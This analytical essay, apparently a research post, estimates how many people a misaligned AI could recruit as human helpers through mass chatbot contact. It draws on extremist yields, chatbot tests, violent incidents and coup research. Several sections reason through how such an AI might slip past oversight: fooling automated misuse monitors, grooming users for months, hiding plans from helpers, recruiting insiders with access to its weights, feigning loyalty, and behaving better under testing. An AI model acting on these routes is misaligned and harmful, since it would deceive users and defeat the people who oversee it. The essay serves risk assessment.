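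The author cites "AI psychosis" as evidence that willing proxies exist. This is an informal term for cases in which long conversations with a chatbot contribute to a loss of contact with reality. Some people affected have wrecked their lives for a chatbot persona. The author concedes that they are probably more mentally ill than average, but expects smarter models to affect more people. Nobody has measured what share of users is affected, so these cases do not give a yield. People in such a state may also make poor operatives.

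Commenters raised other doubts. One argued that AI may take longer to surpass people at persuasion than at mathematics, because evolution has shaped human persuasion much more. Another pointed out that the cult leader Charles Manson relied on drugs and power games as well as words. A third imagined a likeable AI bringing together five skilled people who would not otherwise have cooperated. But this commenter had the impression that the most useful recruits, such as young engineers and security experts, seldom became attached to chatbots, and that about four fifths of those who did were women, mostly older.

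There is some evidence against that last impression. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) write in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), that young men are over-represented among frequent users of AI companions, which are chatbots built for friendship or romance. But frequent users are not necessarily devoted, and neither source gives the share of users who would take a risk for a chatbot.

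*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* describes a hypothetical mass movement whose followers understand the same message in different ways. Believers take it as religion, others see a metaphor for a prosperous partnership with AI, and the shrewdest conclude that the AI will win anyway and that they had better join it. Extremist yields might apply to the believers, but the last group is closer to paid help.

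The author thinks gradual outreach would be safer for an AI than seizing infrastructure, because people notice open threats sooner. But the author thinks the plan works only if AI spends a long time able to shape beliefs but unable to take power directly, and only if one system is far ahead of the rest. If many developers had capable AIs and faster routes to power existed, one of those AIs would probably try a faster route first. The author rates present conditions 2 out of 10 for the dominance of a single system, where 10 most favours the scenario.

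### Why extremist rates may be too high

The Islamic State offered its recruits a faith, a territory, comrades and a way to act on a grievance. An AI pursuing its own ends would have to create substitutes, so the same audience might supply fewer helpers. A territory is not essential, since a few Stormfront members killed people without one. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that it would be easier to win converts to a god that answers prayers than to one that does not. But it also says that religions have mostly grown through high birth rates, conquest or official adoption, because adults resist new beliefs that conflict with the ones they hold.

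An AI could avoid that resistance by adopting a grievance people already had, but its followers would then be committed to the grievance. To get them to work toward anything else, the AI would have to convert them again or hide what the work was for.

Many Western recruits also had friends or relatives in the movement. A companion chatbot might partly replace such a friend, since it is always available and remembers earlier conversations, though it could not travel with a recruit or share the danger. It could introduce recruits to one another, but each introduction would add someone who might go to the police.

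Recruitment by AI may also have a lower yield because AI companies can read conversations on their own services. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, OpenAI's system flags chats in which a user seems to be planning to harm others. Human reviewers then read them and can report an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) adds that the company trains ChatGPT to stop helping when a conversation moves towards threats. An AI that recruited openly on such a service would leave a record of every attempt. A company that found a few of these attempts could withdraw the model, whereas the Islamic State had no single owner who could stop all its recruiters.

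This protection has gaps. The system Gizmodo describes looks for users who are planning violence, but someone an AI asks to rent a server or copy a file wouldn't need to mention violence. The first check is also automated, so a misaligned model might learn to avoid whatever triggers it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which recruitment would probably require.

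Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained files, and run it on a private computer with no company watching. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, warned about such models at the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry set up after the murder of three girls in 2024. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports his evidence that users can remove such a model's safeguards and then question it without restriction. Hadley was worried about people planning attacks, but for recruitment by AI it matters more that nobody else would see what the model wrote.

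### Why they may be too low

An AI might ask for much less than the Islamic State did. The published yields cover only the most extreme acts, counting people who killed, plotted or tried to reach a war zone. Renting property under a false name is also illegal, but many more people would probably agree to do it, and in Karnofsky's scenario such help might be enough. An analyst applying a yield to recruitment by AI should therefore check that the acts are similar, as well as the audiences.

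Conversation may also persuade people better than broadcasting does. Dukić and colleagues cite earlier ISD research that found one-to-one contact more relevant to radicalisation than broad exposure to extremist material. But the Islamic State's recruiters also talked to people privately, so the yield of 4.9 per million Americans who saw the beheading footage already includes whatever those conversations achieved. We don't have a figure for how many people the recruiters talked to. If they talked to 100,000 Americans (an invented figure), including all 300 recruits, the yield would be 3,000 per million people contacted, about 600 times the rate per viewer.

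That higher rate would not apply to an AI that talked to everyone. Human recruiters chose people who already seemed interested, and many of those people had contacted the recruiters first. A chatbot could search for such people too, but the rate of 3,000 per million would then apply only to those it found.

An AI could also have the advantage of patience. Human recruiters sometimes spent months or years on one person, as with the Bratislava attacker. Few movements have enough recruiters to do this for many people, whereas an AI could keep up millions of conversations at once. But people can stop replying, and slower recruitment gives relatives and the police more time to notice.

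A chatbot can also fit its arguments to each user, though at present much of this consists of agreement. Dukić and colleagues cite an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT was ten times as likely to affirm what a user said as to criticise it. Such agreement might strengthen a grievance the user already has. An AI recruiting for itself would have the harder task of leading people towards an aim they did not start with. Agreeing with users is a good way to gain their trust, but it is weak evidence that a chatbot can redirect them.

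The argument from reach is the weakest of these, because a larger audience increases the number of people exposed without raising the yield. It may even lower the yield. Almost half of the people in Cottee and Cunliffe's survey who had seen an Islamic State video had searched for one, whereas most people open a chatbot for other reasons, so the average chatbot user is probably much further from joining an extremist group than the average viewer of those videos.

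### Experiments on persuasion

Direct comparisons with skilled people suggest that AI is already very persuasive. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Donations are better evidence than survey answers because they cost the donor money. But giving to charity is legal, quick and respectable, whereas an operative risks prison, has to keep a secret, and has weeks to reconsider before acting.

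It would also be wrong to triple an extremist yield because an AI persuades three times as many people to donate as human canvassers do. Suppose canvassers persuaded 10 per cent of people and the AI persuaded 30 per cent, a shift of 0.76 standard deviations on the bell curve used earlier for propaganda. If the AI shifted people's willingness to break the law by the same amount, a crime that 1 person in 100,000 would otherwise commit would become about 23 times as common. If the shares were 1 and 3 per cent, the shift would be 0.45 standard deviations and the crime would become about seven times as common. The AI might also have no effect on crime at all, if donating and breaking the law depend on different motives.

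### What chatbots write to extremists

Dukić and colleagues tested how ten chatbots respond to extremist views. Two analysts posed as users who were curious, already convinced or ready to act, and raised antisemitic, misogynistic or anti-migrant ideas. They held 180 conversations of ten prompts each and scored the 1,800 replies from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk).

Arya, a chatbot from the fringe social network Gab, was a clear outlier, giving high-risk replies to 162 of its 180 prompts. The nine mainstream chatbots gave them in about one reply in 30. More than half of the mainstream replies challenged the user or tried to redirect the conversation, and Anthropic's Claude was the only model that consistently calmed conversations down. Two of the companion chatbots, Nomi and Replika, uncritically accepted the user's claims in more than 40 per cent of replies.

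The average risk score for mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. This somewhat supports the argument from patience, although the score was still low. The riskier replies most often endorsed conspiracy theories and were more likely to reinforce a harmful story than to call for violence.

These tests can't be used to calculate a yield because the users were analysts following a script, so there was nobody to persuade. Dukić and colleagues also note that little data connects such conversations with real-world action. The tests covered extremist ideas, not requests to help an AI. Their most useful result is that the choice of chatbot mattered more than what the user wrote. The rate of high-risk replies was 27 times as high for Arya as for the mainstream chatbots, so an average across today's products is a poor guide to how a model with different aims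 would behave. A misaligned model might also behave better in tests than elsewhere.

According to GNET, Jonathan Hall, Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, has warned that terrorists could build chatbots to draw people into extremism. But Dukić and colleagues cite his 2023 report for the view that mainstream models may pose the larger risk, because they are widely available and part of daily life. A mainstream chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can gain more recruits than an extremist one with few users, even if its yield is lower.

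### Violence linked to chatbots

Most of the publicly known cases seem to involve people who used a chatbot to help with a plan. According to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*, Tech Against Terrorism has listed more than 30 cases in which it believes people used AI to prepare or carry out violence, and it connects them with over 70 deaths. The Southport Inquiry heard these totals in evidence, but they are the organisation's own and not findings of the inquiry. The inquiry also heard that the cases involved 11 different models.

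Groups also use AI in this way. Ingram, in *the handler was the app*, describes a Cambridge study by Antonia Juelich, who drew on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival faction in West Africa. The study is about armed groups using AI, not an AI recruiting people. Neither the list nor the interviews can be used to count the people recruited by AI, which is the numerator needed for a yield, just as a list of attackers who used a map would not measure the influence of maps.

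The Florida State University case shows how hard it can be to judge a chatbot's influence, even with a full record. Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter's harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Phoenix Ikner, accused of killing two people there in April 2025, had sent ChatGPT more than 6,600 messages in a year. Many expressed loneliness, suicidal thoughts and an interest in extremist violence. ChatGPT suggested crisis lines and other support, but it also answered his questions on the morning of the attack. Ikner has pleaded not guilty. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, which denies wrongdoing and says it does not tolerate violent use of its tools. The case involved a year of close contact but no attempt by ChatGPT to convert him to any cause or belief.

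Jaswant Singh Chail came closer to being a recruit. In 2021 he went to Windsor Castle to kill Queen Elizabeth II, after a long relationship with an AI "girlfriend" on the companion service Replika. Dukić and colleagues write that Chail came to see the chatbot as an angelic being guiding his destiny, and that its affirmation helped turn a private fantasy into a moral duty. When he asked whether he could succeed even if the Queen was at Windsor, the chatbot replied, "Yes, you can do it" (The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025)).

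In that exchange, Chail named the place himself and the chatbot agreed. Dukić and colleagues say the chatbot never explicitly advocated terrorism, and there is no sign that the killing would have served any aim of its own. Chail's case therefore shows that a person can become devoted to an AI and attempt murder with its encouragement, but not that an AI can choose a task and find someone to do it.

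A lawsuit over Google's Gemini chatbot and a user, Jonathan Gavalas, may be a closer match on that point. Dukić and colleagues cite it as a case in which a chatbot guided a user to consider a mass-casualty event. If that is accurate, the chatbot did more than agree with a plan he already had. But this is an allegation, and even if a court upheld it, one case among hundreds of millions of users would leave the yield almost unknown.

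### Police referrals

Referrals to the police include people who never carried out an attack, but they may not offer a better count. OpenAI made more than 200 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to its post of 30 October, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). HeadTopics reports that all of them concerned credible and imminent attack plans, but the post gives no breakdown. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline either, so outsiders cannot tell whether 200 is a rise.

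The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a figure of 700 million weekly ChatGPT users, so 200 referrals in three months would be one for every 3.5 million users. That rate depends on OpenAI's threshold for referral as much as on how dangerous its users are. In June 2025 the company suspended the account of a person who had repeatedly asked about gun violence, but it did not tell the police. In February 2026 that person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Brian Fishman, who heads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, told the Southport Inquiry that the company had not seen credible and imminent planning at the time. British Columbia is now suing OpenAI, alleging that it failed to warn the police (International Business Times UK's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI, Claims It Failed to Alert Police* (2026)). If OpenAI responds by reporting more accounts, referrals will rise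 even if its users are no more dangerous.

A referral also omits whether the user or the chatbot first suggested the act, the most important fact for estimating AI recruitment. OpenAI plans to start publishing community safety reports in early 2027. If those reports separated the two cases, analysts would have a first count of how often a chatbot proposes a crime and the user takes it seriously.

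## Estimating how many people an AI could recruit through mass contact

To estimate how many helpers an AI could gain by talking to very large numbers of people, an analyst multiplies five numbers:

R = N × Y × c × a × s

R is the number of recruits who act. N is the number of people contacted, meaning those who have at least one conversation in which the AI tries to win their help. Y is the raw yield, and c is the share of those acting who do so because of the contact. The adjustment a allows for differences between an AI and an extremist movement, and s is the share of recruits whom nobody stops before they act.

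### Where the inputs come from

The example below uses 1.2 billion for N. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", and Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman said 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week. These may not be quite the same group, since the total of more than a billion active users that OpenAI announced two months earlier covered all its products, including the programming tool Codex, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Someone with separate work and personal accounts may also be counted twice, and someone who opens ChatGPT once a month is missing from most weekly totals.

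The raw yield of 5 per million is the rounded rate for Americans who saw some of the Islamic State's beheading footage. It counts 300 people who left the United States, or tried to, over several years, so any total based on it also covers several years. The rate may also be a poor guide to users in other countries, since the number of foreign fighters per Muslim resident varied more than 10,000-fold between countries.

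The share of recruitment caused by the contact is mostly a guess, and the example uses 10 per cent. Estimates that combine the propaganda experiments with different assumptions about how a change in attitude affects a rare act range from about 7 to 57 per cent, and the experiments could not rule out zero.

The adjustment for AI is a pure guess. A value of 1 means the AI recruits as well as the Islamic State did. The true value could be lower, because an AI has no territory or comrades to offer, or higher, because it can hold millions of private conversations. The adjustment also has to account for any difference between what the AI asks people to do and what the Islamic State asked.

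Some evidence on s, the share of people not stopped, comes from jihadist cases. Of the 94 Americans whom Bergen and colleagues named, 27 (29 per cent) reached Syria, and plotters carried out 24 (23 per cent) of the 106 plots Hegghammer studied. A quarter is a reasonable starting point, but people doing less conspicuous work for an AI might get caught less often. OpenAI says it is a difficult, long-term challenge to recognise risks that become clear only over time, because the signs can be spread across many messages, and its work on this so far covers only self-harm and harm to others. If the yield counts only completed acts, s should be 1, because the yield already excludes people who were stopped.

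### A worked example with 1.2 billion people

At a yield of 5 per million, 1.2 billion contacts would produce 6,000 people who act or try to. If the contact caused a tenth of those cases, that would be 600 people. The next table repeats the calculation for other yields, with the adjustment for AI set to 1.

| Raw yield | People who act or try to | Caused by the contact (a tenth) | Not stopped (a quarter of those) |
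|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 120 | 12 | 3 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,200 | 120 | 30 |
| 5 in 1 million | 6,000 | 600 | 150 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 | 1,200 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 120,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 |

All these figures assume that every user is contacted by a system that is trying to recruit them. But people today mostly open ChatGPT for their own purposes, and nobody has shown that any chatbot is running its own recruitment campaign.

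The lowest yield, one in 10 million, is about the rate for Americans who might have acted on the Islamic State's propaganda without any personal contact. The highest, one in 10,000, is close to the rough estimate of 93 plotters per million Stormfront accounts. The bottom row is therefore hard to believe, because it would require the average chatbot user to be about as likely to act as someone who had registered on a white-supremacist forum.

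The formula also assumes that recruits increase in proportion to contacts. An audience of 1.2 billion is about 20 times the 61 million Americans who saw the footage. If recruits instead grew with an elasticity of 0.43, the illustrative value used for account removals, the first total would be about 1,100 rather than 6,000.

### Which input matters most

The table below gives a range for each input and compares the ranges on the same logarithmic scale as the earlier calculation of uncertainty. Assuming the errors are independent, an input's share of the uncertainty is the square of its range's width on that scale, divided by the sum of all five squares.

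| Input | Low | High | Basis for the range | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 0.8 billion | 1.8 billion | Company's claim, widened by guesswork | 1% |
| Raw yield | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | Extremist movements | 58% |
| Share caused by the contact | 2% | 50% | Experiments and case files, with much guesswork | 13% |
| Adjustment for AI | 0.1 | 10 | Guess | 26% |
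| Share not stopped | 20% | 80% | Jihadist cases at the low end, a guess at the high end | 2% |

The combined estimate has a midpoint of about 150 people and a range from about 2 to 14,000. The total would be 0.03 people with every input at its lowest value and 720,000 with every input at its highest.

The raw yield contributes the most uncertainty to the estimate, but only because the range for the AI adjustment is fairly narrow. If an AI could be 100 times better or worse than the Islamic State at recruiting, instead of ten times, the adjustment would account for 58 per cent of the uncertainty and the yield for about a third. A difference that large could easily arise if the AI asked people to do something much less dangerous than fighting in a war. With either range, a more accurate count of ChatGPT's users would barely improve the estimate.

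The midpoint, about 150, is also a poor guide to the expected number of recruits. If the logarithm of the total follows a bell curve and the range of 2 to 14,000 covers 95 per cent of outcomes, the average is about 2,200, or 14 times the midpoint. Most of that average comes from unlikely cases in which the yield and the adjustment are both high. Those cases matter most for risk, and reporting only the midpoint would hide them.

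### A comparison with known cases

Tech Against Terrorism has listed more than 30 cases of violence or planned violence that it links to AI. Suppose that, on a stricter reading of the public record, 15 people had used a chatbot before an attack or attempted attack. Dividing 15 by 1.2 billion users gives about 12 per billion, which is roughly 400 times lower than the yield of 5 per million. Using 30 people would give 25 per billion.

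The true value could be higher than either figure, because the count of cases is incomplete. A case becomes public only if investigators look at the attacker's chats and then disclose them. The cases also involve several companies' products over several years, so one company's weekly users in 2026 are the wrong denominator.

A strict count of people whom an AI recruited for its own ends could also be lower than these figures, or even zero, because most of the known attackers seem to have used a chatbot for help with their own plans. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* describes two such cases from 2025. Matthew Livelsberger consulted ChatGPT before he blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, and a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, allegedly used a chatbot to write a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three girls at a school. The Algemeiner mentions a man accused of using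 ChatGPT to plan a fire that killed 12 people in California. Even Jaswant Singh Chail told his chatbot that he intended to assassinate the Queen before it praised him for the idea.

As far as anyone knows, no AI has tried to recruit people through mass contact, so the number of recruits and the number of people exposed are both zero, and the yield is undefined. By the rule of three, finding no recruits among 1.2 billion people would put an upper bound of 2.5 per billion on the yield only if all 1.2 billion had been exposed to a recruitment attempt.

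### Emotional attachment and willingness to act

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of vulnerability. Among people active in a given week, an estimated 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At the same rates, 1.2 billion users would include about 840,000 people in the first group and 1.8 million in each of the others. The groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice.

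These estimates are rough. OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods improved, and that detecting rare conversations means accepting some false alarms. To illustrate with an invented rate, if the system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 for psychosis or mania, 5 of every 7 people it flagged would be false alarms.

Even an exact count would measure vulnerability, not willingness to act. Someone attached to a chatbot may want company and reassurance, and a request to break the law could end the relationship. A person with psychosis may struggle to follow a plan or keep it secret, and relatives or doctors may already be watching closely. McCauley and Moskalenko estimated that only one in 100 people with radical ideas acts on them. The people in that estimate already approved of violence, which users attached to a chatbot may not.

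For all 6,000 people in the worked example to come from the 1.8 million attached users, one attached user in 300 would have to act. Nobody has tested whether that rate is plausible. Researchers could start by comparing how often attached users and other users agree to a small, legal favour that inconveniences them, although such a favour is very different from a crime.

The published rates might also be too low for an AI trying to recruit its users, because it would have an incentive to encourage attachment to itself. OpenAI, by contrast, trains ChatGPT to encourage relationships with other people, and said that its October 2025 update had cut undesirable responses about emotional reliance by roughly 80 per cent.

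### How many helpers would matter

Small forces have sometimes seized a country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that some succeeded with "just a few battalions" when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, so a few battalions are comparable in size to the 600 or 6,000 people in the worked example.

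But the resemblance is misleading. Soldiers in a battalion have weapons and training, live in the same place and answer to one commander. If the 6,000 were spread evenly across the world's nearly 200 countries, there would be about 30 in each, most with ordinary jobs and no useful access. The count of coups also leaves out failed attempts.

Mass contact is unlikely to recruit people with access to a particular system. Suppose 10,000 of ChatGPT's users have jobs that give them access to a system the AI needs, such as the computers that store its weights. At a yield of 5 per million, the AI would expect to recruit 0.05 of them. To expect one recruit, it would need a yield of 1 in 10,000, the highest in the scenario table. An AI that wanted insiders would do better to identify them and spend months on each, but none of the yields from extremist recruitment measure how well that would work.

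*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* similarly questions whether an AI would need "vast hordes" of followers at first. Its author thinks the first targets would be the heads of AI companies. These companies' models write code that runs almost everywhere, so an AI that won over one company's head could spread spyware through that code and gain access to the company's users. If the argument is right, one such recruit could matter more than the other 5,999, but the essay's evidence that these people would be easy to persuade is mostly the author's impression of their personalities.

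#### Secrecy

Every person the AI contacts might report it. If each contact has a small chance q of leading to a report, the chance that the AI gains its first recruit before the first report is:

P = Y / (Y + q)

If the AI contacts people one after another, one person in 1,000 reports it, and the yield is 5 recruits per million, the AI has only about a one in 200 chance of gaining a recruit before it is reported. Contacting all 1.2 billion users would produce about 1.2 million reports and 6,000 recruits, or 200 reports per recruit. The first recruit would be likely to come before the first report only if fewer than one contact in 200,000 led to a report.

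An AI could reduce this risk by talking about ordinary subjects for months and then making an explicit request only to the people most likely to agree. Suppose it asked 60,000 people and 6,000 agreed. If 1 per cent of those who refused reported it, there would still be 540 reports. Some reports would go unread, and others might sound like delusions. But on a company's own service, one credible report could lead staff to search the records for similar conversations.

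The recruits could also give the plan away. If each has a 1 per cent chance of telling someone during a year, and they act independently, a group of five has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the secret for that year. The chance falls to 37 per cent for 100 people and about 0.2 per cent for 600. If each recruit had only a 0.1 per cent chance of talking, a group of 600 would have a 55 per cent chance of keeping the secret. An AI can limit the damage by telling each person very little, and a deceived helper cannot reveal a plan he doesn't know about. But this makes it harder for helpers to work together without the AI.

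#### Replacing people with AI

Forethought argues that advanced AI could make human helpers unnecessary. Today, even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order or expose a plot. Building a private army takes many people a long time, which makes secrecy almost impossible. If AI systems could do that work and control robots that replace soldiers, a coup would need few supporters or none. Forethought expects that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if each copy needed no more computing power than the human brain. A few thousand recruits would add very little to the labour of those copies. They would be valuable for what the copies lacked, such as a legal identity or permission to enter a building.

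AI systems can already do some illegal work without recruiting anyone. According to Engadget, OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hacking a company is still far from running a country, and Forethought's argument requires AI much more capable than existing systems. Most of its military scenarios also require armed forces to have deployed autonomous weapons widely.

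The study is also mainly about people using AI to seize power, rather than an AI acting for itself. But it considers a case in which the plotters' AI systems only pretend to be loyal and later take power from them. The AI systems would then have deceived the plotters into helping them, and there might be only one plotter.

Some people could help a coup just by not opposing it. Forethought points out that coups often succeed because they seem certain to, which discourages opposition. In one of its scenarios, plotters hack a system that advises military officers and use it to tell them that the coup already has broad support. The officers' inaction could decide the outcome, even though they would not count as recruits under any definition used for extremist yields.

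A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asked what an AI would do with power if it could persuade anyone but still needed humans to keep civilisation running. Another replied that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the production of robots to do the work, and only then take over. In that scenario, the AI would need the cooperation of a large workforce for years, but almost none of those workers would know they were helping it take over.
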